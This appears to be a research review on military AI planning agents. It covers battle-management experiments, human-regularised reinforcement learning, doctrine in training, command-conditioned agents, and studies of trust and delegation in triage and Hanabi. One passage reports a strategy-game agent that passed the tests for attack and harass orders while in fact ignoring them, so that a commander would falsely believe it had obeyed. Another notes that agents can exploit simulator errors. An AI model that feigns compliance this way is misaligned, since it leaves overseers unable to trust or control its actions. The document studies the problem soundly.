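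In the summer of 2025, the Air Force experiment DASH-2 tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the AI tools responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams of people alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley reports that their accuracy was on par with people's, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent.

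Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series, was more cautious. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example of the errors, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

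An officer could easily miss that error, because the plan looks normal and the weapon would be right on a clear day. Checking is also slow. An officer who spent only ten seconds on each of an hour's 6,000 recommendations would need almost 17 hours to check them. At 70 per cent validity, 1,800 of the recommendations would be wrong.

DASH-3 followed in the autumn and required fuller plans. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

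The comparison favours the machines, because the 97 per cent belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes the human planners in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate its ability. If six tools each produced sound plans 80 per cent of the time, and raters judged 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91 per cent. An 11-point gain from luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a comparison with the best human team would have been fairer.

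The people also worked under handicaps, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, and the people often forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

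The human score may therefore partly measure memory under pressure. Experienced planners working on familiar problems, with their usual data, might do much better. But commanders sometimes have to plan quickly with unfamiliar information, so an advantage under those conditions would still be useful.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the raters were, what exactly made a plan "tactically valid", or whether the raters knew which plans came from machines. A rater might recognise a machine's plan by its tidy format, or mark down a hurried human plan for leaving out details its author took for granted.

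A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how much work a plan needs. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. One rater might pass such a plan and another might fail it, much as the Fort Benning officers' verdicts depended on the form they used.

### Sound plans that nobody in the room had made

Despite these faults, DASH shows that officers can judge a plan without asking whether they would have made it. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target by several routes, each with different risks and needs for refuelling or jamming. An officer would choose one route but could accept several as workable.

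The numbers from DASH-2 support the same conclusion. If people write 10 options and machines write 300 different ones, at most 10 of the machines' options can match the people's. Even if only half of the machines' options are valid, at least 140 of those 150 are plans that nobody in the room had proposed. Matching a human plan therefore can't have been a condition for approval. But many of these plans were probably small variations on familiar ones, such as another aircraft carrying the same missile, so the figures don't show that officers would approve a completely unfamiliar strategy.

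In DASH-3, 52 per cent of the plans written by people fell short. An agent that imitated those planners perfectly would have reproduced their mistakes.

Officers may still find it hard to separate the two judgements. One of Toubman's instructors said that several manoeuvres by the machine-made opponents were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. He may have been right, and Toubman suggests filtering out such manoeuvres in future. But an advantage that appears two minutes later is easy to miss in a recording, and the instructor had no way to rerun the fight. Researchers could test for one by removing the manoeuvre, repeating the engagement a few hundred times and checking whether Red does worse.

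## Can agents be trained to fight more like people, and what does it cost?

Designers who want an agent to fight more like an officer can have it copy recorded play, penalise it for straying from human choices, build doctrine into its training, or leave part of the fighting to scripts. Some of these methods reduce performance, while others improve it because an agent with human examples doesn't have to discover everything by itself.

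### Copying people first

The simplest method is imitation learning, which trains a program on recorded situations until it assigns a high probability to what the person did in each. The training uses no reward and no information about whether the person won.

Programs trained this way are often weaker than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Maia chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. Go programs that copied top players reached only a middling expert level. This is probably because the programs learn the moves without the calculation behind them. A program that copies officers might learn that they halt at the edge of a wood, but not that they do so because they suspect an ambush.

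An agent can also imitate some of a player's behaviour better than the rest within one game. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (Smid, van der Putten and Plaat, 2025) combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning to make the enemy in a turn-based tactics game fight like the player it faced. The enemy copied players' defensive behaviour well but not their attacks.

Designers can also start with imitation and let reinforcement learning improve on it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a StarCraft II program called AlphaStar. It first learned to predict people's actions in recorded games, which made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then played for 44 days against a growing collection of other agents and finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. During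 this second stage, it lost points whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation model. In some games it also earned points for following a strategy sampled from human play, such as the order in which a player had constructed buildings.

To see how much each use of human play mattered, the researchers trained simplified versions on one map and rated their strength on a scale where a program that never acts scores zero.

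| Use of human play | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation model | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this kind of scale, a 380-point lead means winning about 90 per cent of games, so the penalty for straying from the imitation model made the agent much stronger. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it will use them badly. Random trial and error is very unlikely to get past that stage, but human players have already done so. The version without human play might have improved with more training, since these tests were much shorter than the full run.

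AlphaStar also had human-like limits on how fast it could react and act, which a professional player approved. Tightening the limit on actions made the agent worse, but so did loosening it, possibly because the agent then focused on detailed control of individual units. A human-like limit can therefore leave performance unharmed, or even improve it, if designers set it at the right level.

Military researchers rarely have recorded games to start from. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, had none for their simulator of battalion attacks, a project of Airbus and the German Army, so they tried battles fought by scripts. These sped up early learning but fixed the agent on certain behaviours and interfered with later training. The researchers dropped the scripted battles and gave the agent easy battles first, then harder ones.

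### A penalty for leaving human play

AlphaStar's penalty is an example of human-regularised training, which is reinforcement learning with a charge for straying from a model of human play. Write $h(a)$ for the probability that a person would choose action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the value the agent expects from it, and $\pi(a)$ for the agent's own probability of choosing it. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \parallel h)$$

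The first term is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent to the human model, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the designers choose. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between actions can help, which requires

$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives the solution:

$$\pi(a) \propto h(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

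The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. When $\lambda$ is large, these factors are close together and the agent plays like the human model, but when $\lambda$ is small, its choices depend mostly on value.

Suppose that, at the bridge, 60 per cent of officers would flank through the wood, 30 per cent would attack along the road, and 10 per cent would send infantry across the river upstream to take the bridge from behind. The agent estimates the values of these plans at 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 respectively.

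| | Wood | Road | Upstream | Average value | Agreement with a random officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.16 | 46% |
| Agent, λ = 5 | 58% | 30% | 12% | 1.18 | 45% |
| Agent, λ = 1 | 48% | 30% | 22% | 1.28 | 40% |
| Agent, λ = 0.2 | 4% | 5% | 91% | 1.92 | 13% |

The agent loses most of its resemblance to officers as it gains most of the extra value. At λ = 1 it still looks much like a group of officers but gains only 0.12, while at λ = 0.2 it gains 0.76 and does what few officers would do.

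The penalty discourages departures from human practice whether they are real discoveries or exploits of simulator errors. Suppose the simulator makes the river too easy to cross, and the upstream crossing is really worth only 0.5. The officers' mixture of plans is then worth 1.01, while the agent with λ = 0.2 gets only 0.55. Staying close to human practice therefore gives some protection against a bad simulator, but it makes the agent perform worse whenever the simulator is right.

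The formula also never gives any probability to an action that the human model rules out. That would stop an agent from sending thirty scouts up the road as bait if no officer in the records had done so, but it would also stop the agent from finding a good plan that nobody had tried. Real models usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the agent can still choose a rare action if its value is high enough. An action that people choose once in 10,000 times has to be worth about $8.7\lambda$ more than the wood before the agent chooses the two equally often.

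### Results from board games

Jacob and colleagues applied this idea to programs that search ahead before each move. In chess, adding a search tied to the 1900-level Maia model raised the share of its moves that matched people's from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. In Go, the share rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. The programs also became much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90 per cent of games against the original model while still predicting people's moves better than it did. When the researchers tied the search too loosely to the model, the chess program matched people's moves less often than the model did without search. This may help explain why other researchers have found that search makes chess models less human-like.

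They then tested it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders at the same time and need each other's support to get far. In the version the researchers used, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. Diplomacy is closer to a battle than chess is, because a player orders many units at once and must work with people who have their own habits.

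With λ = 0.1, the program matched human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it matched human orders better and scored about 5 per cent more than search without the penalty. A program trained purely by self-play matched only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built the penalty into training. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions scored 27 and 26 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for an average player, and were rated first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

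The purely self-taught program, DORA, scored 13 per cent and came 32nd. It had already beaten people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, so it was not simply weak. Its low score with six human players fits the argument that self-play produces conventions that partners don't share.

The margins of error were about 4 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. They also asked three expert players to judge the programs without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The panel was small, but this is one of the few results in which experts preferred a learning agent as a partner.

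Diplodocus did not stick closely to human play, however. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001 but assumed that the other players' λ could be up to a thousand times higher, so it mostly pursued its own score while expecting others to act like people. An artificial commander might likewise use a human model to predict what Red or a neighbouring battalion will do, rather than to restrain its own plans.

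The experiments also suggest that starting from imitation is not enough to keep an agent's play human-like. Agents that started this way but trained without a penalty for departing from human play drifted away from it. Diplodocus, which trained with the penalty, kept predicting human moves well while its score rose.

### Half an hour of driving

A more recent study suggests the method may need very little human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road. Cars that learned only from each other could drive in ways other drivers would not expect, such as threading through narrow gaps. The researchers then added a penalty for straying from a model of human driving and tested the cars among recorded human traffic.

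| Human driving used | Crashes the car caused | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of examples, the cars caused two thirds fewer crashes and completed no fewer trips, but they left the road more often. Ten minutes of examples made them worse overall. A program trained mainly by imitating 52 days of driving caused crashes in 1.6 per cent of trips and completed only 65 per cent safely. The recorded drivers could not react to the cars, so the test measures whether a car fits in with human habits but not how people would respond to it.

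Thirty minutes of driving data, at ten decisions a second, contains about 18,000 decisions. A commander who gave orders every five minutes in a six-hour battle would make 72, so matching that number would take 250 battles. The real gap is smaller because a driver's decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, but battles vary much more than roads do. A short set of examples would probably be most useful for conventions that officers share, such as how infantry tell artillery to stop firing.

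### Doctrine as a starting position

Armies have few recorded battles but plenty of doctrine. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, tested whether doctrine could guide learning in StarCraft II. Eight allied marines fought eight enemy marines on a map with two hills. The doctrine was the single envelopment, which was also the manoeuvre in the Blue commander's plan for the bridge. The agent earned 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and lost no points for its own casualties.

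The researchers trained four versions of the agent, ten times each. In the first, all the marines started together and the agent learned everything from reward. In two others, the marines started in two separate groups, placed for an envelopment, and the agent learned how to move them. In one of these two, the enemy could see both groups as soon as it detected either. In all the other versions, it could see only the group it had detected. In the last version, the marines also started in two groups, but a script marched both into position before the agent took over.

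| Use of doctrine | Enemy's view | Battles won | Marines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One group | 70% | 2.4 |
| Starting positions | One group | 91% | 2.1 |
| Starting positions | Both groups | 100% | 1.8 |
| Starting positions and scripted approach | One group | 93% | 2.8 |

Doctrine improved the average result, mostly by preventing failures. Three of the ten agents without doctrine learned to do nothing, which kept their marines alive but rarely won. None of the agents with doctrine did this. But with only ten runs per version, the evidence is weak. If all ten runs of one version reached a perfect record and seven of another's did, a standard test would put the chance of a gap at least that large arising from luck alone at about 21 per cent.

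It's also unclear how much of the gain came from doctrine. Marines who start in two places can already attack from two directions, while the agents without doctrine had to discover that they could split up. A fairer comparison would have included two groups placed at random. Adding the scripted approach brought almost no further wins, and the agents lost more marines on average.

Basak and colleagues judged for themselves whether doctrine made behaviour more realistic, by watching replays of the best agents. With doctrine and two starting positions, one group learned to lure the enemy back past a hill, where the other ambushed them, a tactic an officer would recognise at once. The researchers conclude that learning alone found no coordinated behaviour of military use. Yet their best agent without doctrine advanced, fell back to draw the enemy out, and then concentrated its fire, which also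 sounds fairly military. Officers who didn't know which agent was which might have rated the two similarly.

### Objectives in plain language

In the German project, people instead state what they want in words. In the 2022 version, the agent gave its orders as short sentences from a 125-word vocabulary, such as telling two companies to attack an enemy from the left, and scripts carried them out. The agent needed about 38 per cent as many training samples as an earlier version that had to choose among 58,000 moves. Möbius and colleagues caution that the two are not fully comparable, because the scripts now handled part of the task.

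The training took no account of doctrine or of whether movements looked tactical, but as the agent improved, it shifted from mostly frontal attacks to attacks from the north or south. Flanking is in the manuals because it tends to work, so an agent trained in a reasonable simulator may learn it without being taught doctrine.

A year later the team used language to instruct the agent instead. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues showed that a single policy moved differently in the same battle when told to attack as quickly as possible than when told to lose as few of its own troops as possible. Training with three priorities instead of one slowed learning at first but later produced more wins, apparently because the agent had to try more kinds of plan.

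The designers wrote a reward function for each priority, and the agent learned to connect the sentence stating it with the behaviour the reward favoured, so an officer could not hand the agent a field manual and expect it to comply. Despite the paper's title, the demonstration is about objectives. The researchers did not measure obedience to doctrine, which they say their groundwork should make possible later.

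The method may still be more useful than copying doctrine. It lets a commander choose between speed and low losses for each battle instead of relying on a penalty fixed before training, so she has some control over the agent's priorities even if its manoeuvres remain unfamiliar.

### Learned plans, scripted soldiers

Designers can also guarantee some familiar behaviour by writing it as fixed rules instead of letting the agent learn it. Black and Darken did this in the hybrid that beat both a script and a purely learning agent. Each learning manager commands three units and sends them to one of 49 areas on the map. The units travel there by a simple rule, attacking any enemy within range on the way, and then fight by the script. The manager chooses a new area only when all its surviving units have arrived.

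The hybrid brought a large gain in performance. Its average score was higher than the script's in all five sets of scenarios, although the scores ranged from 13 to 692. The gain probably comes mostly from having far fewer decisions to learn than an agent that moves every unit. But Black and Darken tested the hybrid only against the script it had trained against, so a human opponent might find weaknesses that the script did not expose.

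The paper did not measure whether the hybrid fought more like a person. Its units fight by rules that people wrote, so a single skirmish should look familiar. The manager learns from reward where to send them, so a surprising plan would appear in that choice. This arrangement might satisfy a commander who worries about strange tactics, but perhaps not one who worries about needless sacrifices, because the manager could still send three units to a hopeless position while each followed its rules.

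### Orders that change nothing

If a commander mainly wants control, an agent that obeys orders might matter more to her than one that fights like her. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre with the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences. The agent plays MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight.

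The agent always has four orders in force, one each for its economy, the kinds of units it builds, its military posture and its workers. There are 16 possible orders, and each has a test that the program can check, such as whether new units are of the requested type. Training maximises success in the game while requiring the agent to pass each test at least 80 per cent of the time. Write $J$ for the game result, $\rho_c$ for the pass rate on order $c$, and $w_c$ for a weight. Training then aims to maximise

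$$J + \sum_c w_c\,(\rho_c - 0.8)$$

and raises $w_c$ whenever the agent falls short on that order. By the end, the agent passed every test between 75 and 100 per cent of the time.

Leenders and colleagues then checked whether the orders made any difference. They stopped training, brought the agent to a suitable moment in a game, and gave it either a standard set of orders or the same set with one order changed.

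| New order | What they measured | Standard orders | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Build heavy units | Heavy share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Build ranged units | Ranged share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Go on the offensive | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy's (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass the enemy | Share of workers in enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

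The agent followed orders about building but ignored orders to attack or harass, even though it passed the tests for both 79 per cent of the time. The test for attacking applied only once the agent had an army, and by then it often advanced whatever its orders. In one set of positions it passed that test eight times out of eight, but it advanced just as far under every other posture. A commander who ordered an attack and saw one would reasonably believe the agent had obeyed. To find out, she would have to give it a different order in the same position. The researchers now recommend building this kind of check into training.

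The agent trained with orders was no weaker overall than one trained without them. It won significantly more often against three of the four strongest opponents, and there was no significant difference against the other nine. Against one of those three, it won 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the agent trained without orders. These results come from one training run of each agent and one map. The agent did no better when it could change its orders during play than when it kept one good set throughout, so the gain seems to come from training with varied orders.

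An agent that follows orders faithfully can lose because the orders are bad. Against one opponent, the agent won all eight games when told to build light units, but lost all eight from the same positions when told to build heavy ones.

### Poor examples

The same problem affects every method that relies on people. Guo and colleagues note that the quality of human demonstrations often limits imitation learning.

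The weakest Maia chess models seem to play better than the people they copy, because each player blunders in their own way and the model favours moves that many players share. But a model will still copy mistakes that most people make. If officers usually leave the same flank unguarded, a model trained to imitate them will too.

Training on reward can correct mistakes that officers share, if the penalty for departing from human play is light enough. Suppose the route through the wood, which 60 per cent of officers prefer, is a trap worth −1 instead of 1. The agent still takes it 48 per cent of the time with a penalty weight of λ = 5, 11 per cent with λ = 1, and almost never with λ = 0.2. This correction works only if the simulator includes the trap. If officers avoid a road because tanks always break down on it, and the simulator doesn't model breakdowns, training will push the agent towards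 using the road even though the officers are right to avoid it.

Some evidence from chess is encouraging. When Jacob and colleagues added search to a Maia model, its predictions of human moves improved most for players stronger than those it had learned from. Search thus made the program play more like a better human, at least while it was kept fairly close to human play. However, the chess program knew the rules exactly, which is not possible in any simulated battle.

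Corbett's proposal to start training from the platoon leader's own plan would give the agent only one example, perhaps from a tired lieutenant. If that plan is bad, the agent would also have only a few hours to learn a better one.

Designers could instead have experts screen the examples and keep only the sound ones. If half of them failed, as about half of the human plans in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment did, a small collection would become even smaller. That could hurt performance, since the cars trained on ten minutes of human driving did worse than the cars trained on none.

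## Does resemblance make people readier to trust and delegate?

Making an agent fight more like an officer is worth a loss of performance only if officers then trust it more or delegate more to it. The most direct evidence comes from battlefield medicine, where researchers tuned machines to match a particular medic's priorities and asked whether that medic would delegate decisions to them.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

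DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. DARPA says the programme investigates whether aligning AI with individual people affects their willingness to delegate to it in high-stakes fields where experts disagree. Here, an aligned AI is one that weighs a hard choice as a particular person would.

The researchers describe each person by a few decision-maker attributes, which are lasting tendencies that show when a choice has no right answer. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

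- *Merit focus:* how far a medic considers whether a patient is to blame for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus:* how far she favours patients with ties to her own unit.
- *Personal safety:* how much weight she gives to her own safety under threat.
- *Search or stay:* how readily she leaves her current patients to look for others.

Two good medics can differ on all four attributes. People's scores also predicted the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties in a freer virtual-reality exercise, so the attributes seem to reflect more than how people fill in forms.

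The researchers measure an attribute by giving a person a series of short dilemmas. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how other trials in the programme turned the answers into an alignment score. Researchers in those trials scored each answer on the attribute and smoothed the scores into a curve showing how often the person leans each way. They did the same for the machine and compared the two curves using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which chess researchers also use to compare playing styles. A smaller divergence means closer alignment.

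As a simplified example, suppose a medic can treat either several moderately injured soldiers or one who is close to death, and she chooses the group 80 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, a machine that chooses the group 90 per cent of the time has a divergence from her of about 0.01, while one that chooses it 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.40.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The researchers assessed each participant, then picked the machine settings most like and least like that person. Participants saw triage decisions from an aligned machine, a misaligned machine and an untuned baseline, and rated their trust in each.

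Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched machines to people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched them on several, which means alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when people had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

### How a weak correlation can produce an 85 per cent preference

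Suppose a trusting medic rates the aligned machine 4.2 and the baseline 4.0, while a suspicious colleague rates them 2.2 and 2.0. Almost all the variation in these four ratings comes from the difference between the two medics, so alignment explains very little of it. But both medics would choose the aligned machine every time.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose half the ratings are of aligned machines and half are of baselines. A correlation of 0.22 then means that aligned machines score about 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. Let $\rho$ be the share of the remaining variation that comes from some medics being more trusting than others. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the probability that a medic rates her aligned machine above the baseline is

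$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 62 per cent if $\rho = 0$, 67 per cent if $\rho = 0.5$ and 84 per cent if $\rho = 0.9$. General trustfulness would therefore have to account for about nine tenths of the remaining variation, which seems like a lot. Choosing between two machines probably also makes people notice differences that they overlook when rating each one separately.

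Medics had to pick one of the machines even if they would rather have kept the decision themselves. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures which machine they preferred, not whether they were willing to delegate at all.

The baseline was also a fairly weak comparison. Tuning may make a machine's choices more consistent, and people may like consistency whatever the machine's priorities are. Comparing the aligned machine with the misaligned one would control for this, since both were tuned, but McVay and colleagues give the 85 per cent figure only for the baseline. They also report that the aligned and baseline machines differed by more than people's own attribute scores varied, so a medic choosing between machines modelled on two of her colleagues might have a much weaker preference.

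### Other triage trials

Cohn and colleagues' trials produced less consistent results. In the first trial to test trust, 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics judged decision-makers without knowing whether they were people or machines. The trial measured alignment on two attributes: how much a person prioritises saving the most lives and how much weight they give to patients' later quality of life. Alignment on neither attribute significantly predicted trust. The researchers asked only about 12 questions per attribute, although they estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50, so the trial could have missed a real effect.

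For the next trial, the researchers simplified the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries. Alignment on saving lives now predicted both trust and delegation, but alignment on quality of life did not. They then replaced the experts' fixed scores for each answer with a scale based on how a separate group of people had answered. With the new scores, alignment on both attributes predicted trust and delegation.

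The new scoring may well be better, since it depends less on experts' opinions about what each answer means. But the researchers developed it after the old method failed on one attribute, and trying a second method makes a favourable result by chance more likely. McVay and colleagues' finding is somewhat reassuring because it involves different attributes.

A pilot study with civilians supports the same conclusion. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 people without medical training and showed them AI decisions that either agreed or disagreed with their own. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half the people who saw an AI disagree with them rated their trust in it at 4 or higher, about 65 per cent of those who saw it agree would do so.

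Smith and colleagues also varied whether the machine gave reasons for its decisions. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the decision, so they seem to have strengthened trust more than they created it. A clear explanation may therefore not win over an officer who dislikes an agent's plan. However, leaving out explanations had no statistically significant effect overall, and trained officers may get more from explanations than novices do.

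*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, states the same conclusion in its title. It also deals with triage decisions that have no single right answer. Its subject and terms are too close to those of In the Moment to count it safely as independent confirmation.

Britain has since run its own trials with DARPA's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the trials, held in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton. Medics first went through desktop and virtual-reality scenarios that measured their attributes. They then reviewed the responses of a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate.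 The researchers told them only afterwards that it was an AI. The announcement gives no results, so the trials don't yet add to the evidence.

### From triage to battle

The triage researchers deliberately chose problems without right answers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios designed to test AI on one attribute at a time. When the medical facts don't settle a choice, the decision-maker's priorities are almost all that's left to judge. Battles also involve conflicts of values, but they have outcomes too, such as whether Blue takes the bridge by nightfall. An officer may care less about an agent's priorities if it keeps failing to achieve its objectives.

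The machines in these trials also differed from battle agents in that none had learned its priorities by trial and error in a simulator. Most were language models set to favour one priority or another, and Cohn and colleagues also used a system that looked up similar past cases. People judged a handful of separate choices, whereas an artificial commander might issue hundreds of connected orders.

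The idea of an attribute does carry over to agents that learn from reward, though. The number of points that a reward function deducts for each soldier killed is a kind of attribute, and designers could set it to match a particular commander. They might show her pairs of simulated outcomes, such as a bridge taken with two platoons lost and a bridge not taken with none lost, and infer from her choices how she weighs casualties against objectives. They could then train one agent with her weighting and another with a very different one, and see which she prefers. That would test whether the triage finding holds for such agents.

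One of DARPA's stated goals for In the Moment is a theory that predicts delegation across fields. Until someone has tested such a theory, we can only guess how well a 0.22 correlation among medics applies to battalion commanders.

### A learned partner in a card game

The best evidence on how people react to agents that learned from reward comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five coloured piles in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see her partner's cards but not her own, and players can communicate only by giving a limited number of hints about colour or number. She has to work out why her partner gave a particular hint, much as one company commander might have to interpret another's movements when the radios are down.

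In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory paired 29 people with two artificial partners for three games each. SmartBot followed handwritten rules, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning with a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Players did not know which partner was which.

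Scores did not differ significantly between the partners, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. One player scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the form allowed. Another complained that Other-Play ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

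The ten players who rated themselves as less experienced judged the partners about equally, but the 19 more experienced players judged Other-Play much more harshly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner. This is a problem for battle agents, because their users would be experts.

With only 29 players and widely varying scores, the study may have failed to detect a real difference in performance between the two partners. The preference also looked weaker in a later study.

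*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) involved 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated their teamwork. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. The researchers consider this broadly consistent with their 2021 study, although that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. The difference may be because the 2021 group contained more keen players, who were the ones who disliked Other-Play.

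Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, another form of reinforcement learning. It discourages the private conventions that self-play tends to produce. In the simplest version, agents rely only on what the cards and hints establish. So a learned agent can be a popular partner without copying people, at least if its moves make sense to someone who has never trained with it.

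Siu and colleagues also measured each agent's behaviour in games with other agents and compared it with the human ratings. The correlations below leave out an agent that moved at random.

| What they measured | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other agents trained the same way | 0.23 |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
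| Discarding cards it knew it could play | −0.20 |

The score a person achieved with an agent poorly predicted how much they liked it. Obvious blunders also mattered. Players could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43 per cent of the complaints about played cards concerned a card that was certain to fail given the information the agent already had.

The researchers estimate that a rise of one percentage point in knowingly wasteful discards lowers the rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But none of the seven agents in this comparison discarded playable cards more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate extrapolates beyond their data. With only seven agents, one that was unpopular for some other reason could also change these correlations substantially.

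A third experiment appears to favour human-likeness more strongly. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with a learned agent. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale, giving the person an average of 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

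However, the learned agent had trained with only one partner, the same rule-based agent. Agents trained this way usually make more mistakes with any other partner. The low rating may therefore be due to bad play, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of unfamiliar play.

### Other reasons to trust a machine

Predictability could explain much of people's apparent preference for human-like machines. People have a lifetime's practice at guessing what other people will do, so a human-like agent is easier to anticipate, but an unfamiliar agent can also become predictable if it behaves consistently. *Position*, a paper calling for AI that mirrors human reasoning, argues that likeness makes a system easier to understand and trust. In its survey, many users called such likeness essential when they cared about the reasons behind a judgement. People may sincerely want this and still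 be happy with an agent that reasons differently but makes its intentions clear, as the off-belief agents' ratings suggest.

Repetition can make an agent predictable without making it a good partner. In the larger Hanabi study, people rated agents higher when their actions were more varied. Siu and colleagues point out that a partner who discarded a card every turn would be perfectly predictable but a terrible player. An artificial commander that always attacked along the road would also be easy to predict, for Red as well as for its own side.

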